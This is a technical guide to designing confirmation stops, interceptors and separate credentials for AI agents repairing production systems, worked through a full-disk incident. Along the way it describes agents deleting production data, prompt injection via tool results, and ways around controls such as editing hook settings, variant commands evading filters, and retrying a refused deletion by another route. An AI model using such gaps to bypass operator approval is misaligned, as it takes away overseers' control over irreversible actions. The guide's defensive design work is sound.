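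Someone also has to learn of the deletion in time to reverse it. In July, prabhuthedev03 (2026) reported in *Restore deleted PostgreSQL volume within 48-hour window* that they had deleted a production volume while troubleshooting a crash and received no restoration email. They already knew about the mistake, but a team whose agent had made it might have depended on the email. The tool's reply also matters. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon describes repeating a deletion because the success message did not mention the 48-hour window and the volume was still on the list. An agent that received the same message could easily repeat the deletion too, or try a more drastic command.

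The delay can cause problems even when nobody makes a mistake. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, an anonymous user complains that a deleted volume still counted towards the account's limit and blocked a new deployment. If someone deletes a volume by mistake, the service has no data until the volume is restored, so a reversible deletion can still cause an outage.

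Other providers allow less time or none. NetApp keeps a deleted volume for at least 12 hours by default, so a deletion at 8 p.m. on Friday could become final at 8 a.m. on Saturday, before anyone is back at work. Akamai's *Delete a volume* warns that the action cannot be undone. A team that switches providers therefore has to classify the deletion tool again, even if the tool's name stays the same.

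A developer can also remove a dangerous action. Prisma, a database toolkit, has dropped its reset command from version 8 because coding agents kept wiping production databases (Madden, 2026, *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*). An agent with full SQL access could still delete the tables directly, so removing the command helps most when the agent's other tools are tightly restricted.

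The payments team could make step 6 reversible too, by having the agent copy the rows to other storage, check that the copy is complete, and only then delete the originals. A delay like Railway's wouldn't work here, because rows awaiting deletion would keep filling the disk. Copying 40 million rows takes time, and payments would keep failing until it finished, but the team could put the rows back if the log table turned out not to be the cause.

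## Choosing where the workflow stops for confirmation

Once a team knows which steps are writes and which writes are irreversible, it can choose where the workflow waits for the operator. The four main options compare as follows in the disk incident.

| Placement | Requests | What the operator can catch | What the operator can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before every tool call | 7 | Any call that looks wrong by itself, including a read that would leak data | Harm that builds up over several calls |
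| Once, between the diagnosis and the first write | 1 | A wrong cause or a poor remedy, before anything has changed | A wrong argument in a later command, or a departure from the plan |
| Before each irreversible write | 2 | A wrong deletion or an ill-timed restart | Harm from a reversible write, such as closing the ticket too early |
| Only at the end | 1 | A bad result, if it is visible by then | The chance to prevent anything irreversible |

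Stopping before every tool call is the most thorough option, but most of the confirmation requests are for harmless reads. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, counted how often different stopping points would have interrupted agents in recorded benchmark runs. In 1,209 runs without an attack, the agents made 8,761 tool calls, or about seven per run. Stopping before each write would have produced 1,895 requests, while stopping before only the most severe actions would have produced 1,087, or less than one per run.

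Stopping less often also pauses fewer harmful actions. In 29 other runs, an attacker's planted instructions had worked and the harmful action was identifiable. Stopping before writes would have paused that action in 18 of them, and stopping before severe actions would have paused it in 9. The 11 runs that the stop before writes missed all involved fetching web pages, which can send data out. When Waghmare and Sufi treated a fetch as a write if the agent had already read data, the stop covered all 29 runs and added nine confirmation requests in the harmless runs. Correcting the classification therefore added far fewer requests than stopping before every read. The runs all come from one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a pause only prevents harm if the operator then refuses the action.

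Frequent confirmation requests also change how people answer. A developer interviewed in *Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) said repeated confirmations had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

Even an attentive operator can miss harm that no single call reveals. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv, and the agent later asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look fine, so the operator can't see the problem without knowing how the agent made the file.

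### Why the end is too late

Stopping at the end requires only one request and lets the operator judge a finished result. That suits work such as a draft or an unmerged code change, which has no effect until someone accepts it. In the disk incident, however, the request would arrive after the rows were gone, and refusing it would not bring them back. *Revisable by Design* (2026) states as a principle that once an agent has taken an action with no exact inverse, no later step can avoid the burden of making up for it, however good the model is. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls a request that follows an irreversible action "notification rather than control".

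Waiting until the end can also make a reversible change harder to undo, because other people may have built on it. When Waghmare and Sufi restored a file from a copy saved before the agent's edit, they also erased what a simulated colleague had added since.

The operator also has to learn that there is something to undo, and the agent may not mention it in its final message. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents requests such as cancelling a named customer's flight, where the search displayed one matching reservation but gave a count of two. In a version where the agent could undo the action, 12 of 13 older models went ahead in at least some runs. Eleven of those 12 told the user about the doubt in at most half of the runs in which they acted. The newest Claude and GPT models avoided the mistake in the main test by opening the second record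 before acting.

### Scheduling stops to save time

A stop can also come partway through a task. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) developed a method for choosing when to stop. They first watched eight people supervise agents on five tasks: planning a trip, filling a shopping cart, turning invoices into a spreadsheet, editing an image and playing a cooking game. Participants checked every step of the first task and only the final result of the other four. Seven of the eight were dissatisfied with checking only at the end, but one said of checking every step, "I'd rather do it myself".

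The participants usually followed the same four stages:

1. Confirmation: they compared the result with what they wanted (all 40 trials).
2. Diagnosis: if it looked wrong, they went through the steps from the beginning to find the first error (35 trials).
3. Correction: they told the agent what to do differently (33 trials).
4. Redo: they waited while the agent repeated the work from the wrong step onwards.

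Zhou and colleagues then built a model that chooses the stops to minimise the expected time spent on these stages. It assumes that every result is clearly right or wrong and that the person can tell which when the workflow stops. In the model, one wrong step makes all later steps wrong, and the person looks for the first error by working forward from the last confirmed step. Once the person has confirmed a step, the model treats all earlier ones as correct.

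Suppose the person has confirmed step *i* and the next stop comes after step *j*. If the times are the same for every step, the expected time until the whole task is correct is:

*T*(*i*, *j*) = *confirm* + *P* × *V*(*j*) + Σ *F*(*m*) × [(*m* − *i*) × *diagnose* + *correct* + (*j* − *m* + 1) × *redo* + *V*(*m* − 1)]

- *confirm* is the time to check the result at a stop, *diagnose* the time to inspect one step, *correct* the time to explain the fix, and *redo* the time the agent needs to repeat one step.
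- *P* is the chance that every step from *i* + 1 to *j* is right.
- *F*(*m*) is the chance that step *m* is the first wrong one. The sum covers every *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*.
- *V*(*j*) is the expected time remaining after step *j* if all later stops are in the best places.

An algorithm starts at the end of the task, where there is always a stop, and works backwards to find the best next stop from each step.

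In one of their simulations, an agent edits an image in 16 steps. Confirming takes 10 seconds, inspecting a step takes 3, and redoing a step takes 10. An extra stop after step 8 avoids redoing the last eight steps if the first error came before the stop, and avoids inspecting the first eight if it came after. If the agent gets each step right 91% of the time, the stop saves about 48 seconds on average, far more than the 10 seconds it takes to confirm. At 99%, it saves only about 8 seconds, less than the confirmation takes. In the full simulation, the model stops after nearly every step when accuracy is 70% or less, and only at the end when it is 99%.

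To test the model, Zhou and colleagues had 48 people supervise a simulated agent on shopping, image editing and the cooking game, with intermediate stops in some trials and a single stop at the end in others. Intermediate stops cut the average time from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds (13.54%), and 39 of the 48 participants (81%) preferred them. They saved about 29% of the time when the error occurred early and 2% when it occurred in the middle, but added 4.5% when it occurred late.

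Six of each participant's seven trials contained an error, so the experiment provides little evidence about tasks that go well, where an extra stop only adds time. The schedules were also based on an agent that gets each step right 87.5 to 93% of the time, so it completes only about a third of the tasks without a mistake. A team with a more accurate agent would need fewer stops to save time.

For a production database, the larger problem is the model's assumption that the agent can redo any mistaken step. The operator checks a step only after the agent has taken it, so a stop at step 6 would come after the rows were deleted. Giving step 6 a very long redo time would add a stop after step 5, where the operator could catch a wrong diagnosis. But if the deletion command itself was wrong, every schedule would still incur the full redo time. The model would also drop the intermediate stops for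 a very accurate agent, even if a rare mistake could destroy the only copy of the data. Zhou and colleagues recognise this limit and suggest that future work look at mandatory stops before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent appears.

### A rule for harm

For a write that could do lasting damage, a team can compare the loss that a stop would prevent with the cost of asking. This is the same comparison as for whole incidents, applied to one action. Let *p* be the chance that the action is wrong, *L* the loss if it is, *d* the chance that the operator catches it, and *c* the cost of asking. Without a stop, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With a stop, it is *p* × *L* × (1 − *d*), plus *c*. Asking is therefore worthwhile when:

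*p* × *L* × *d* > *c*

Suppose *p* is 2% and *c* is $5, which pays for three minutes of an engineer's time at $100 an hour.

| Loss if wrong (*L*) | Chance of catching it (*d*) | Average loss prevented | Worth asking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 50% | $500 | Yes |
| $50,000 | 5% | $50 | Yes |
| $3,000 | 50% | $30 | Yes |
| $3,000 | 5% | $3 | No |
| $200 | 50% | $2 | No |

When *d* falls from 50% to 5%, perhaps because the operator has begun to approve almost everything, the smallest loss that justifies asking rises from $500 to $5,000. Asking about the $50,000 action is still worthwhile, but it lowers the expected loss only from $1,000 to $950 per action, because the operator approves 19 out of 20 wrong actions. Raising *d* back to 50% would cut the expected loss by another $450 per request. The chance of catching an error therefore matters as much as the placement of the request, and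 it varies widely with what the operator sees and how often requests come.

The standard cost-loss model, which *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) applies to faulty answers, is the same rule with the assumption that the reviewer catches every error. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) instead models a helper who answers correctly 80% of the time, unhelpfully 15% and wrongly 5%. In its example, a robot whose diagnosis is right 40% of the time should ask for help, because the expected cost is 5.4 units for asking and 7.0 for acting. If the diagnosis is right 80% of the time, the robot should act, because the expected cost is 4.8 units for asking and 3.0 for acting.

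### What the rule leaves out

The $5 covers the operator's attention but not the delay. Participants in the study by Hossain and colleagues took a median of 16 to 39 seconds per decision, depending on the interface, but reaching the operator can take much longer, especially at night. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) accounts for the delay by multiplying the expected wait by its cost per period. If failed payments cost the company $100 a minute, a five-minute wait raises *c* from $5 to $505, slightly more than the $500 that asking would save. A whole plan takes longer to review than one command. In the study by Felder and colleagues, developers using the built-in plan mode of their assigned coding agent, Claude Code or Codex, spent an average of 8.2 minutes reviewing and revising a plan, including the agent's revision time. Those plans were for new software features, so reviewing a plan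 for a three-step repair should take less time.

The rule also assumes that the operator approves every correct action. Participants in the study by Hossain and colleagues refused 8 to 14% of legitimate requests. If an operator refuses one correct action in ten and each refusal causes $50 of extra work, asking costs about $5 more, which doubles *c*. A wrongful refusal during an outage could cost much more than $50.

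The estimates are uncertain, and a team should not rely only on the agent's own estimate of *p*. *Act or Escalate?* (DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested eight models on decisions such as loan approvals and found that they overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of 304 comparisons. Past incidents are a better source, though a team may have only a few that resemble the current case. *L* is even harder to estimate because the worst loss may never have happened before.

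If its estimates are uncertain, the team can decide whether the workflow should stop using the highest plausible values, then the lowest. If the decision is the same for both, better estimates would not change it. The workflow should always stop when nobody can set an upper limit on the possible loss, as with a deletion that has no tested backup.

### Approving a whole plan or each write

An operator who approves the repair plan before the first write can judge whether the remedy fits the cause. A request to approve a single write gives the operator much less information for making that judgment. For example, "Restart the payments service" sounds sensible during an outage caused by a full disk, whether or not the agent has found out why the disk filled up.

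A plan is a weaker basis for approving commands than the commands themselves. As *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* points out, someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in a low-level argument. The plan "Delete old log rows" may be right even if the command contains the wrong date. Operators may also read the plan too quickly. Felder and colleagues interviewed ten practitioners. Six described skimming plans or limiting the time they spent on them, and five had accepted plans they did not fully understand. They often did so because they could reverse the work or planned to inspect it later, but a permanent deletion cannot be undone, even if someone inspects it later.

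Agents do not always follow the plan, either. Felder and colleagues had 16 developers review and accept 32 plans, then let agents carry them out unsupervised. The developers had added 51 requirements that could be traced into the finished work, and the agents met 42 of them. They met 31 of 33 when the plans had explicit checks, but only 11 of 18 with the built-in plan modes. The samples are small, but six of the seven requirements missed in the built-in modes concerned tests, final verification or working in small increments. If the plan for the full disk said to copy the rows, check the copy and then delete the originals, an agent might skip the check.

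Permission given in advance may also be looser than permission given at the time. In the initial sample of *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who wrote four rules before a simulated day of agent actions blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than people who approved actions as they came up. Only 16 people wrote rules, and the evidence about plans is indirect because a general rule is vaguer than a repair plan.

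It is best for the operator to approve the plan once, which covers its reversible writes, and for the workflow to stop again before each irreversible write. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) likewise lists both a plan preview and confirmation of steps that are irreversible, ambiguous or outside the usual scope. If the plan changes, the operator should have to approve it again.

An operator who has already agreed to the plan will probably approve a second request automatically if it only repeats the first. The second request should therefore include something the operator could not have known earlier, such as whether the copy is complete. If there is nothing new to add, because the plan already contains the exact command and the deletion comes first, one request can cover both the plan and the deletion.

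### The stops in the disk incident

The agent should run steps 1 to 5 without asking, then make its first stop to show the operator the suspected cause and the proposed repair. Using the earlier figure of one harmful change in nine incidents, and assuming that each harmful change costs $50,000 and the operator catches half of them, this stop prevents an average loss of about $2,800 per incident. If delay costs $100 a minute, that justifies a wait of almost 28 minutes.

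The team can avoid most of that wait by changing the order of the repair. It could authorise the agent in advance to enlarge the disk only once, up to a fixed size, and restart the payments service. If an unnecessary enlargement costs $200, waking someone to approve it is not justified under the rule. The restart may cut off a few payments in progress, but a longer outage would probably lose more. Payments could then resume within minutes, and the decision about the 40 million rows could wait until morning. The larger disk might also fill up if the underlying cause continued, so the agent should alert the operator as soon as it enlarges the disk.

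If the operator approves deleting the rows, the agent should first copy them to other storage. The second stop comes after the copy and immediately before the deletion, when the operator can check the copy, the exact command and whether the table is still the likely cause. This stop protects the data only if every way of deleting the rows, including through a direct database connection, requires passing through it. If the team has not authorised a restart in advance, approval of the plan can cover one restart of the payments service, once the disk has free space.

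The last stop comes before step 8, when the operator checks that payments are going through and disk use has stopped rising. This stop keeps the agent from closing the ticket while the fault continues, but it comes too late to protect the rows because the repair is already done. The agent asks for confirmation three times in all, compared with seven if it had to ask before every tool call.

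## Intercepting the tool call outside the model

An instruction such as "ask before deleting anything" can drop out of the agent's context during a long session, as Summer Yue thinks happened with her inbox. Even if it stays, other text the agent has read, such as the ticket or the logs, may contradict it. AWS's *Get user confirmation before invoking action group function* recommends confirmation because an agent will, it warns, comply with any instruction in the data a tool returns. The warning is too strong, since current models ignore many planted instructions. But the logs in the disk incident may contain text that strangers typed, and the safety of 40 million rows should not depend on how the model reacts to it.

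The stop therefore belongs in ordinary software between the model and the tools. This software, the interceptor, catches a tool call after the model issues it and before it runs. It applies the same rule whatever the model writes with the call. If the model writes "the operator has approved this", the call still waits, because the interceptor checks for approval in its own records, not in the conversation.

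Intercepting tool calls works only if the agent cannot edit the interceptor's rules. Coding agents often read their settings from the project folder they edit. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, Claude Code can load interception rules from a settings file in the project, and an agent with write access to that file could remove them. Administrators can instead put the rules in managed settings, which a project's settings cannot switch off. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, keeps its .codex folder read-only even inside folders where the agent may write, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

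The rules also should not depend on another model that reads the same text. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* notes that planted text could lead such a model to mark a dangerous request as low-risk. AWS allows the use of a model's assessment as long as fixed rules re-check it. ActionGuard's judge has this weakness because it reads the session history to decide whether a click needs approval.

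### From tool call to decision

Interception takes seven steps:

1. The model issues a tool call.
2. The interceptor looks up the call's class from the tool, its arguments, its target and what the agent has already done in this task.
3. If the call is a read, the runtime runs it and returns the result.
4. If the call is a write that needs confirmation, the interceptor stores it as a pending action with its exact arguments. It also saves the session, so that the agent can continue later.
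5. The interceptor notifies the operator.
6. The operator approves or refuses on a screen that the agent cannot use.
7. After an approval, a separate component called the executor runs the stored action. After a refusal, or if time runs out, nothing runs. In every case the agent receives an answer and continues.

In pseudocode:

```
function handle(call):
    kind = classify(call)                 # fixed rules
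    if kind == READ:
        return run_with_read_login(call)
    if kind == PREAUTHORISED:             # e.g. one disk enlargement
        return executor.run(call)
    action = save(call, session, status = PENDING,
                  expires = now + 30 minutes)
    notify(operator, action)
    pause(session)

function decide(action, person, answer):  # from the approval screen
    if may_approve(person, action):
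        finish(action, answer)            # APPROVED or REFUSED

function on_timer(action):                # when the time runs out
    finish(action, EXPIRED)

function finish(action, outcome):
    lock action:
        if action.status != PENDING: return
        if now >= action.expires: outcome = EXPIRED
        action.status = outcome
    if outcome == APPROVED: result = executor.run(action)
    else: result = explain(outcome)
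    resume(action.session, result)
```

The lock ensures that only the first answer counts when two operators answer at once or one clicks twice, so the executor runs the deletion at most once.

OpenAI's Agents SDK, a library for building agents, follows almost the same sequence. According to OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, the library evaluates a tool's approval rule just before the tool runs. If the rule requires approval and nobody has approved or rejected the call yet, the library records it, pauses at the end of the turn and gives the application a list of pending calls. The rule can depend on the call's arguments, which is necessary for a SQL tool.

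A careless rule for deciding which tool calls need confirmation can let a write step run without it. Symfony's *Human-in-the-Loop Tool Confirmation*, a guide for users of a PHP framework, includes a sample policy that lets a tool run without asking if its name contains "read", "get", "list" or a similar word. A tool called delete_thread would run without confirmation, because "thread" contains "read".

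### Where the interceptor can sit

A team can put the interceptor in four places, and each has a different view of what the agent does.

| Location | What it sees | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hook in the agent framework | Every tool call the framework makes, including shell commands and edits to local files | What a script does once a permitted command has started it, and anything outside the framework |
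| Agent platform | Calls to the actions that the developer has marked for confirmation | Unmarked actions, and calls the application makes by itself |
| Gateway in front of the tools | Every call that goes through it, from any agent | Calls that go around it, such as a direct database connection |
| Target system | Every request that reaches it, whichever program sent it | Why the agent wants the change |

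A hook is the team's own code that the framework runs at a fixed point. Anthropic's *Intercept and control agent behavior with hooks* describes a hook that runs before a tool call and receives the tool's name and arguments. It can return "allow", "deny", "ask" or "defer". "Defer" ends the turn so that the session can resume later. If several hooks disagree, "deny" overrides the rest. A hook set to run in the background cannot block the call, because the agent carries on without waiting for its answer.

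A hook receives the command but not its effects. If the agent writes a script that deletes rows and then runs it, the second call contains little more than the script's name. The hook also received the call that created the script, but a rule would have to connect the two calls.

Filters can also miss dangerous commands. Anthropic's sample hook runs only for shell commands that use rm, and blocks only those that contain the exact text "rm -rf". The equivalent "rm -fr" gets past it, and find with -delete never triggers it. Such commands still go through the product's usual permission checks, so the gap matters most where someone has relaxed those checks. According to the third-party guide claude.nagdy.me, when a Claude Code hook fails, for example by crashing, the action usually goes ahead unless the team has set the hook to block on failure.

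Amazon Bedrock Agents, an AWS service that runs agents for developers, offers two ways to pause an agent before it acts. With user confirmation, the service sends the application the name and parameters of any action marked for confirmation, and the agent makes the call only if the user confirms. With return of control, the application executes the call itself, and the user can change it first. AWS's *Implement human-in-the-loop confirmation with Amazon Bedrock Agents* gives the example of an employee who asks for 3 days off. The agent checks the request against a balance of 5 days, and the employee then changes it to 100 days. Only the application's own API can catch this change, because the agent has already checked the balance.

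Return of control applies to a whole group of actions, so if a team puts reads and writes in the same group, the agent pauses for every read as well. AWS closed the service to new customers on 30 July 2026 and renamed it Bedrock Agents Classic. In its successor, AgentCore, inline function tools do the same job as return of control, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Agents Classic maintenance mode*.

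A gateway is a server that passes tool calls on to the tools. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced in March that AgentCore's gateway can check each request against written policies. A security team can change these policies without touching the agent's code, and they apply however a developer has built the agent. But a policy can only allow or deny a request, so the team has to add its own code to make a call wait for an operator. This code runs before or after each tool call, according to HKU SPACE's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026). The guarantee in AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* covers only actions that go through the gateway.

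The target system is the last place to stop a request, and the only one of the four that also receives requests from a forgotten script. Railway has a similar check in its command-line program, where the command to delete a file from a volume won't run if an AI agent invokes it. Railway lists no such check for the command to delete a whole volume, which has an option to skip confirmation. The check also depends on recognising that the caller is an agent, so a database permission is more reliable because it depends only on the login.

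However, few databases can hold a deletion for half an hour while someone reads the evidence. The payments team should therefore pause for confirmation in the agent framework, where the evidence is available, and enforce the limit through the database's permissions.

### Separate credentials

A hook on the database tool is not enough if the agent's login can delete rows, because the agent could use the same login from the shell or in a script it writes. The team could add a rule for each route, but it would have to think of them all in advance.

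The agent and the executor use separate credentials. The agent investigates with a read-only login. The executor has the login that can write, runs outside the agent's environment and accepts only actions that the interceptor has recorded as approved or authorised in advance. If the agent bypasses the interceptor and attempts a deletion, the database rejects it.

The agent's login must lack permission to write. Starting its sessions in read-only mode is not enough, because in PostgreSQL the agent can turn that mode off with one command. The team also has to check which database functions the login can call, since some run with their owner's permissions.

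GitHub Agentic Workflows, a system for running agents on software projects hosted on GitHub, separates read and write credentials. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) assumes that an agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't. The agent runs in a container and can read from GitHub but not write to it. To open an issue, it records a request. After the agent exits, fixed checks drop any operation the workflow's author has not allowed, enforce limits such as three pull requests per run, and remove secrets from the text. A separate job with write permission then carries out the remaining operations.

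The agent does not hold the key to the model it runs on, because a proxy in another container keeps it. GitHub also hides selected parts of the machine's file system, so the agent has fewer places to find credentials. It cannot hide everything, because a coding agent needs compilers and scripts. OpenAI explains that Codex's cloud version limits the same risk by making secrets available during setup and removing them before the agent starts.

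GitHub concludes that even a fully compromised agent cannot modify a repository directly. The agent can still request changes, and separate credentials do not ensure that a person reviews them. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, a workflow can publish content or merge a pull request automatically if its author configures it to. The design also works poorly for repairs, because the writes happen only after the agent has finished. In the disk incident, the agent has to know whether the rows were copied successfully before it asks to delete the originals, so the executor must return each result while the session is still open.

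The ability to approve an action is also a credential. In one arrangement that AWS recommends, a paused workflow issues a token and resumes when an approval application returns it. Reviewers use this application, which holds the credentials needed to return the token. An agent with both the token and those credentials could approve a deletion it had requested itself.

### Long waits

An operator may take hours to answer, and the computer running the agent may restart in the meantime. OpenAI's library can convert a paused run into text, which the application stores in a database and reloads later. According to Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input*, a request can stay pending indefinitely, but only while the process keeps running. For longer waits, the "defer" decision lets the process exit and resume later from the saved session. On AgentCore, code that blocks while it waits can stop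 the agent from answering health checks, and AWS ends the session if this lasts 15 minutes.

The saved session includes the application's own data, so the team should keep passwords out of it. The session may also fail to load if the team updates the agent during the wait for approval. OpenAI suggests installing the old and new versions of its library side by side and storing a version number with each session. For incident repairs, cancelling all pending actions when a new version goes live is simpler.

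When the operator answers, the application should resume the saved run rather than start a new user turn, as OpenAI's *Running agents* advises. If the application sent "approved" as an ordinary message, the model would have to issue the call again, and the second call might differ from the one the operator saw.

Every pending action needs an expiry time. LangChain's *Interrupts* says that LangGraph, an agent framework, waits indefinitely by default. An operator who clears old notifications on Monday could then approve a deletion the agent proposed on Friday, for a disk that someone has since replaced. AWS recommends passing an unanswered request to a second reviewer and normally blocking the action if nobody responds. The time limit should depend on how quickly the evidence goes out of date. For the full disk, the workflow might call a second person after ten minutes and let the request expire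 after thirty.

Code can easily treat a missing response as approval. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* shows how to hold an expense claim for up to seven days while waiting for approval. One example stops if no approval arrives in time, but the basic example has no such check. If a timeout returns nothing, as that check implies, the basic example would process a claim that nobody had approved.

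LangGraph has a similar pitfall. It pauses by raising an exception, which programs normally use to signal errors. Programmers often catch every exception so that one error does not stop the program. If such code surrounds the pause, it catches the exception that LangGraph raised, and the workflow may continue straight to the write.

### Several calls, sub-agents and replays

A model can issue several calls in one turn. In the disk incident, it might request the deletion, the restart and the closing of the ticket together. OpenAI's library lets an operator decide on only some of the pending calls, and the approved ones can then proceed. If the operator approved only the call to close the ticket, the ticket would close while the disk was still full. The interceptor therefore needs to know which actions depend on others. GitHub's system has an optional field for listing these dependencies. If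 an action fails, the actions that depend on it do not run, but GitHub does not reverse actions that have already succeeded.

The workflow also has to match each answer to the right question. When parallel branches of a LangGraph workflow pause, the application can match answers to questions by ID, but within a single step, LangGraph matches them by order. If a step requests approval for the restart and then the deletion, but skips the first request when it runs again, LangGraph could treat the "yes" to the restart as approval of the deletion.

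Agents sometimes hand part of a task to another agent. In OpenAI's library, a pending call inside a sub-agent pauses the whole run and appears in the main list. Claude Code runs the same hooks inside sub-agents and passes each hook the identity of the agent that made the call. Neither arrangement covers an agent that runs on another company's servers. When a developer's agent sends Railway's railway-agent a request to fix a service, the developer's hook receives only that plain-language request, not the changes that follow. The developer has to treat the whole request as a write or restrict what the remote agent can do.

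Resuming can also repeat work. LangGraph goes back to the beginning of the step that contained the pause, so any code before the pause runs twice. Suppose one step adds 100 GB to the disk and then asks whether to delete the log rows. When the operator answers, the step reruns and adds another 100 GB. On Railway, the team could not shrink the volume back down.

LangChain advises putting such changes after the pause or in a separate step, or writing them so that repeating them does no harm, as in "set the disk to 300 GB". In the forum thread *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, developers object that splitting steps feels like needless work. They found an internal flag that marks a resumed run, but LangGraph also sets it when retrying a step, so it is not a safe substitute.

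Cloudflare avoids the repetition for model-written code. After an approval, the code starts again from the top, but calls that had already finished return their logged results, and only the approved call runs for the first time. The drawback is that the logged results date from before the wait. If the code measured free disk space at 3 a.m. and the operator answered at 8 a.m., it would still use the 3 a.m. figure.

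### What the agent hears after a refusal

A refused call has to return something for the model to base its next step on. Anthropic notes that the model receives the operator's message and may try a different approach, which is useful if that approach is a better diagnosis. But after a bare "User declined", the model could reasonably treat the refusal as an objection to that particular command and try to empty the table another way.

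A better message gives the reason and the scope of the refusal: "The operator refused to remove any rows from the log table, by any method. The table has been this size for years. Find out what has grown this week." The model may still misread this message, so the interceptor has to check the next write just as strictly. An expired request needs different wording, or the agent may report that the operator rejected the repair when nobody had looked at the request.

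An operator can usually edit a call before approving it, for example by narrowing a deletion's date range. In Anthropic's framework, the model receives the result but is not told about the edit. The tool's result should state exactly what ran, or the agent may continue as though the original deletion had gone through.

Some frameworks let an operator's approval last for the rest of the session. With the "trust" option in Strands Agents' *Human in the Loop*, one approval covers all later calls to the same tool. For a SQL tool, approving a harmless update would also approve a later deletion. AWS advises limiting this kind of approval to a specific command, form of arguments or resource.

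### Steps 5 to 7 of the disk incident

Suppose the payments team has not authorised any repairs in advance. At step 5, the agent concludes that the log table has filled the disk. It calls no tool at this step, so the interceptor has no call to intercept. The team can force a stop by giving the agent a tool for submitting a plan and having the interceptor reject every write until the operator has approved a plan. If the agent skips the plan and tries to delete the rows, the interceptor returns "Submit the cause and the proposed repair first" without disturbing the operator.

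The agent submits its plan to copy the old rows to other storage, check the copy, delete the originals and restart the service once. The operator is in a hurry and approves the plan. That approval covers copying the rows, so the executor copies them.

At step 6, the agent issues the deletion and the restart in the same turn. The interceptor stores the exact deletion command as a pending action, marks the restart as dependent on it, saves the session and notifies the operator, whose answer determines what happens next.

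| Operator's answer | What runs | What the agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| Approves within 30 minutes | The deletion | The number of rows deleted and the free space on the disk |
| Refuses because the table has not grown | Nothing | The reason, and a ban on removing the rows by other means |
| Does not answer | Nothing | A notice that the request expired without a decision |

After a refusal, the agent can still check the metrics and table sizes through its read-only login. If it tries to delete the rows from the shell instead, the database rejects the command.

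At step 7, the interceptor itself measures the free disk space before it allows the restart. Since an ordinary PostgreSQL delete returns little space to the disk, the restart could remain blocked even after an approved deletion. The agent would then have to propose a different repair, which needs a new approval.

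## What the operator needs to see before approving

When the interceptor holds the deletion at step 6, the operator has to judge whether the old log table filled the disk and whether deleting 40 million rows is a good remedy. The operator can't judge either from the command alone. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt was part of the problem because it showed a command instead of its effect. One prompt showed "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. In another case, Codex displayed a long line of shell script that only replaced "hello" with "replaced" in one file.

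A request to approve a write should show six things.

| What the request shows | What the operator can judge | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for and against the diagnosis | Whether the cause is right | Queries that the runtime runs or has recorded |
| The exact action and its target | Whether this is the intended command, on the intended system | The stored pending action |
| The changes it would make | Whether it does more than its name suggests | A dry run |
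| The expected effect | Whether it would fix the fault | The agent's prediction, next to the result of the dry run |
| The way back | How bad a mistake would be | The backup system |
| The user's original restriction | Whether the user allowed this at all | The ticket, quoted word for word |

The facts most likely to change the decision belong in the first few lines of a request, because many people read only part of it. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 33.6% said they skim requests, 31.8% check the file named in the request and 25.2% concentrate on the command or title. These figures are self-reported, so the true share of skimmers may be higher.

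### Evidence for and against the diagnosis

An agent can sound confident in its conclusion without having investigated thoroughly. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 754 recorded faults in two applications. The best scores for naming both the right component and the type of fault were 78% on one application and 68% on the other. GPT-5 reached the right diagnosis without collecting all the evidence needed to confirm it in 33.1% and 29.4% of cases on the two applications. Newer models may investigate more thoroughly, but an operator still needs to see more than the conclusion to know whether the agent confirmed its diagnosis or was lucky.

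The evidence an agent cites can also be wrong when the diagnosis is right. *TriFleetRCA* (2026) reports five runs in which the fault was blocked DNS (the system that turns names into network addresses). The model found the cause but cited the wrong evidence in every run. The request should therefore link to the log lines themselves. Practitioners in a focus group for *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (2026) valued the evidence section of a diagnosis because it helped them find the relevant logs before they accepted or rejected the cause. They also complained that wrong timestamps made the logs hard to find, and suggested including a time window.

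A vague diagnosis is hard to check. In an example from *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), the model gave a "backend service, API, or database" as the cause of failing file uploads, when the real cause was a configuration change in a load balancer. "The log table filled the disk this week" is a better diagnosis even though it is wrong, because the operator can refute it with one query.

The agent in the disk incident had no need to run that query. It listed the table sizes, saw that the log table was the largest and stopped looking. A team can't count on an agent to search for evidence against its own diagnosis, so the team should write the check in advance. Whenever an agent proposes to free disk space, the runtime could query how much each table and everything else on the disk grew in the past seven days.

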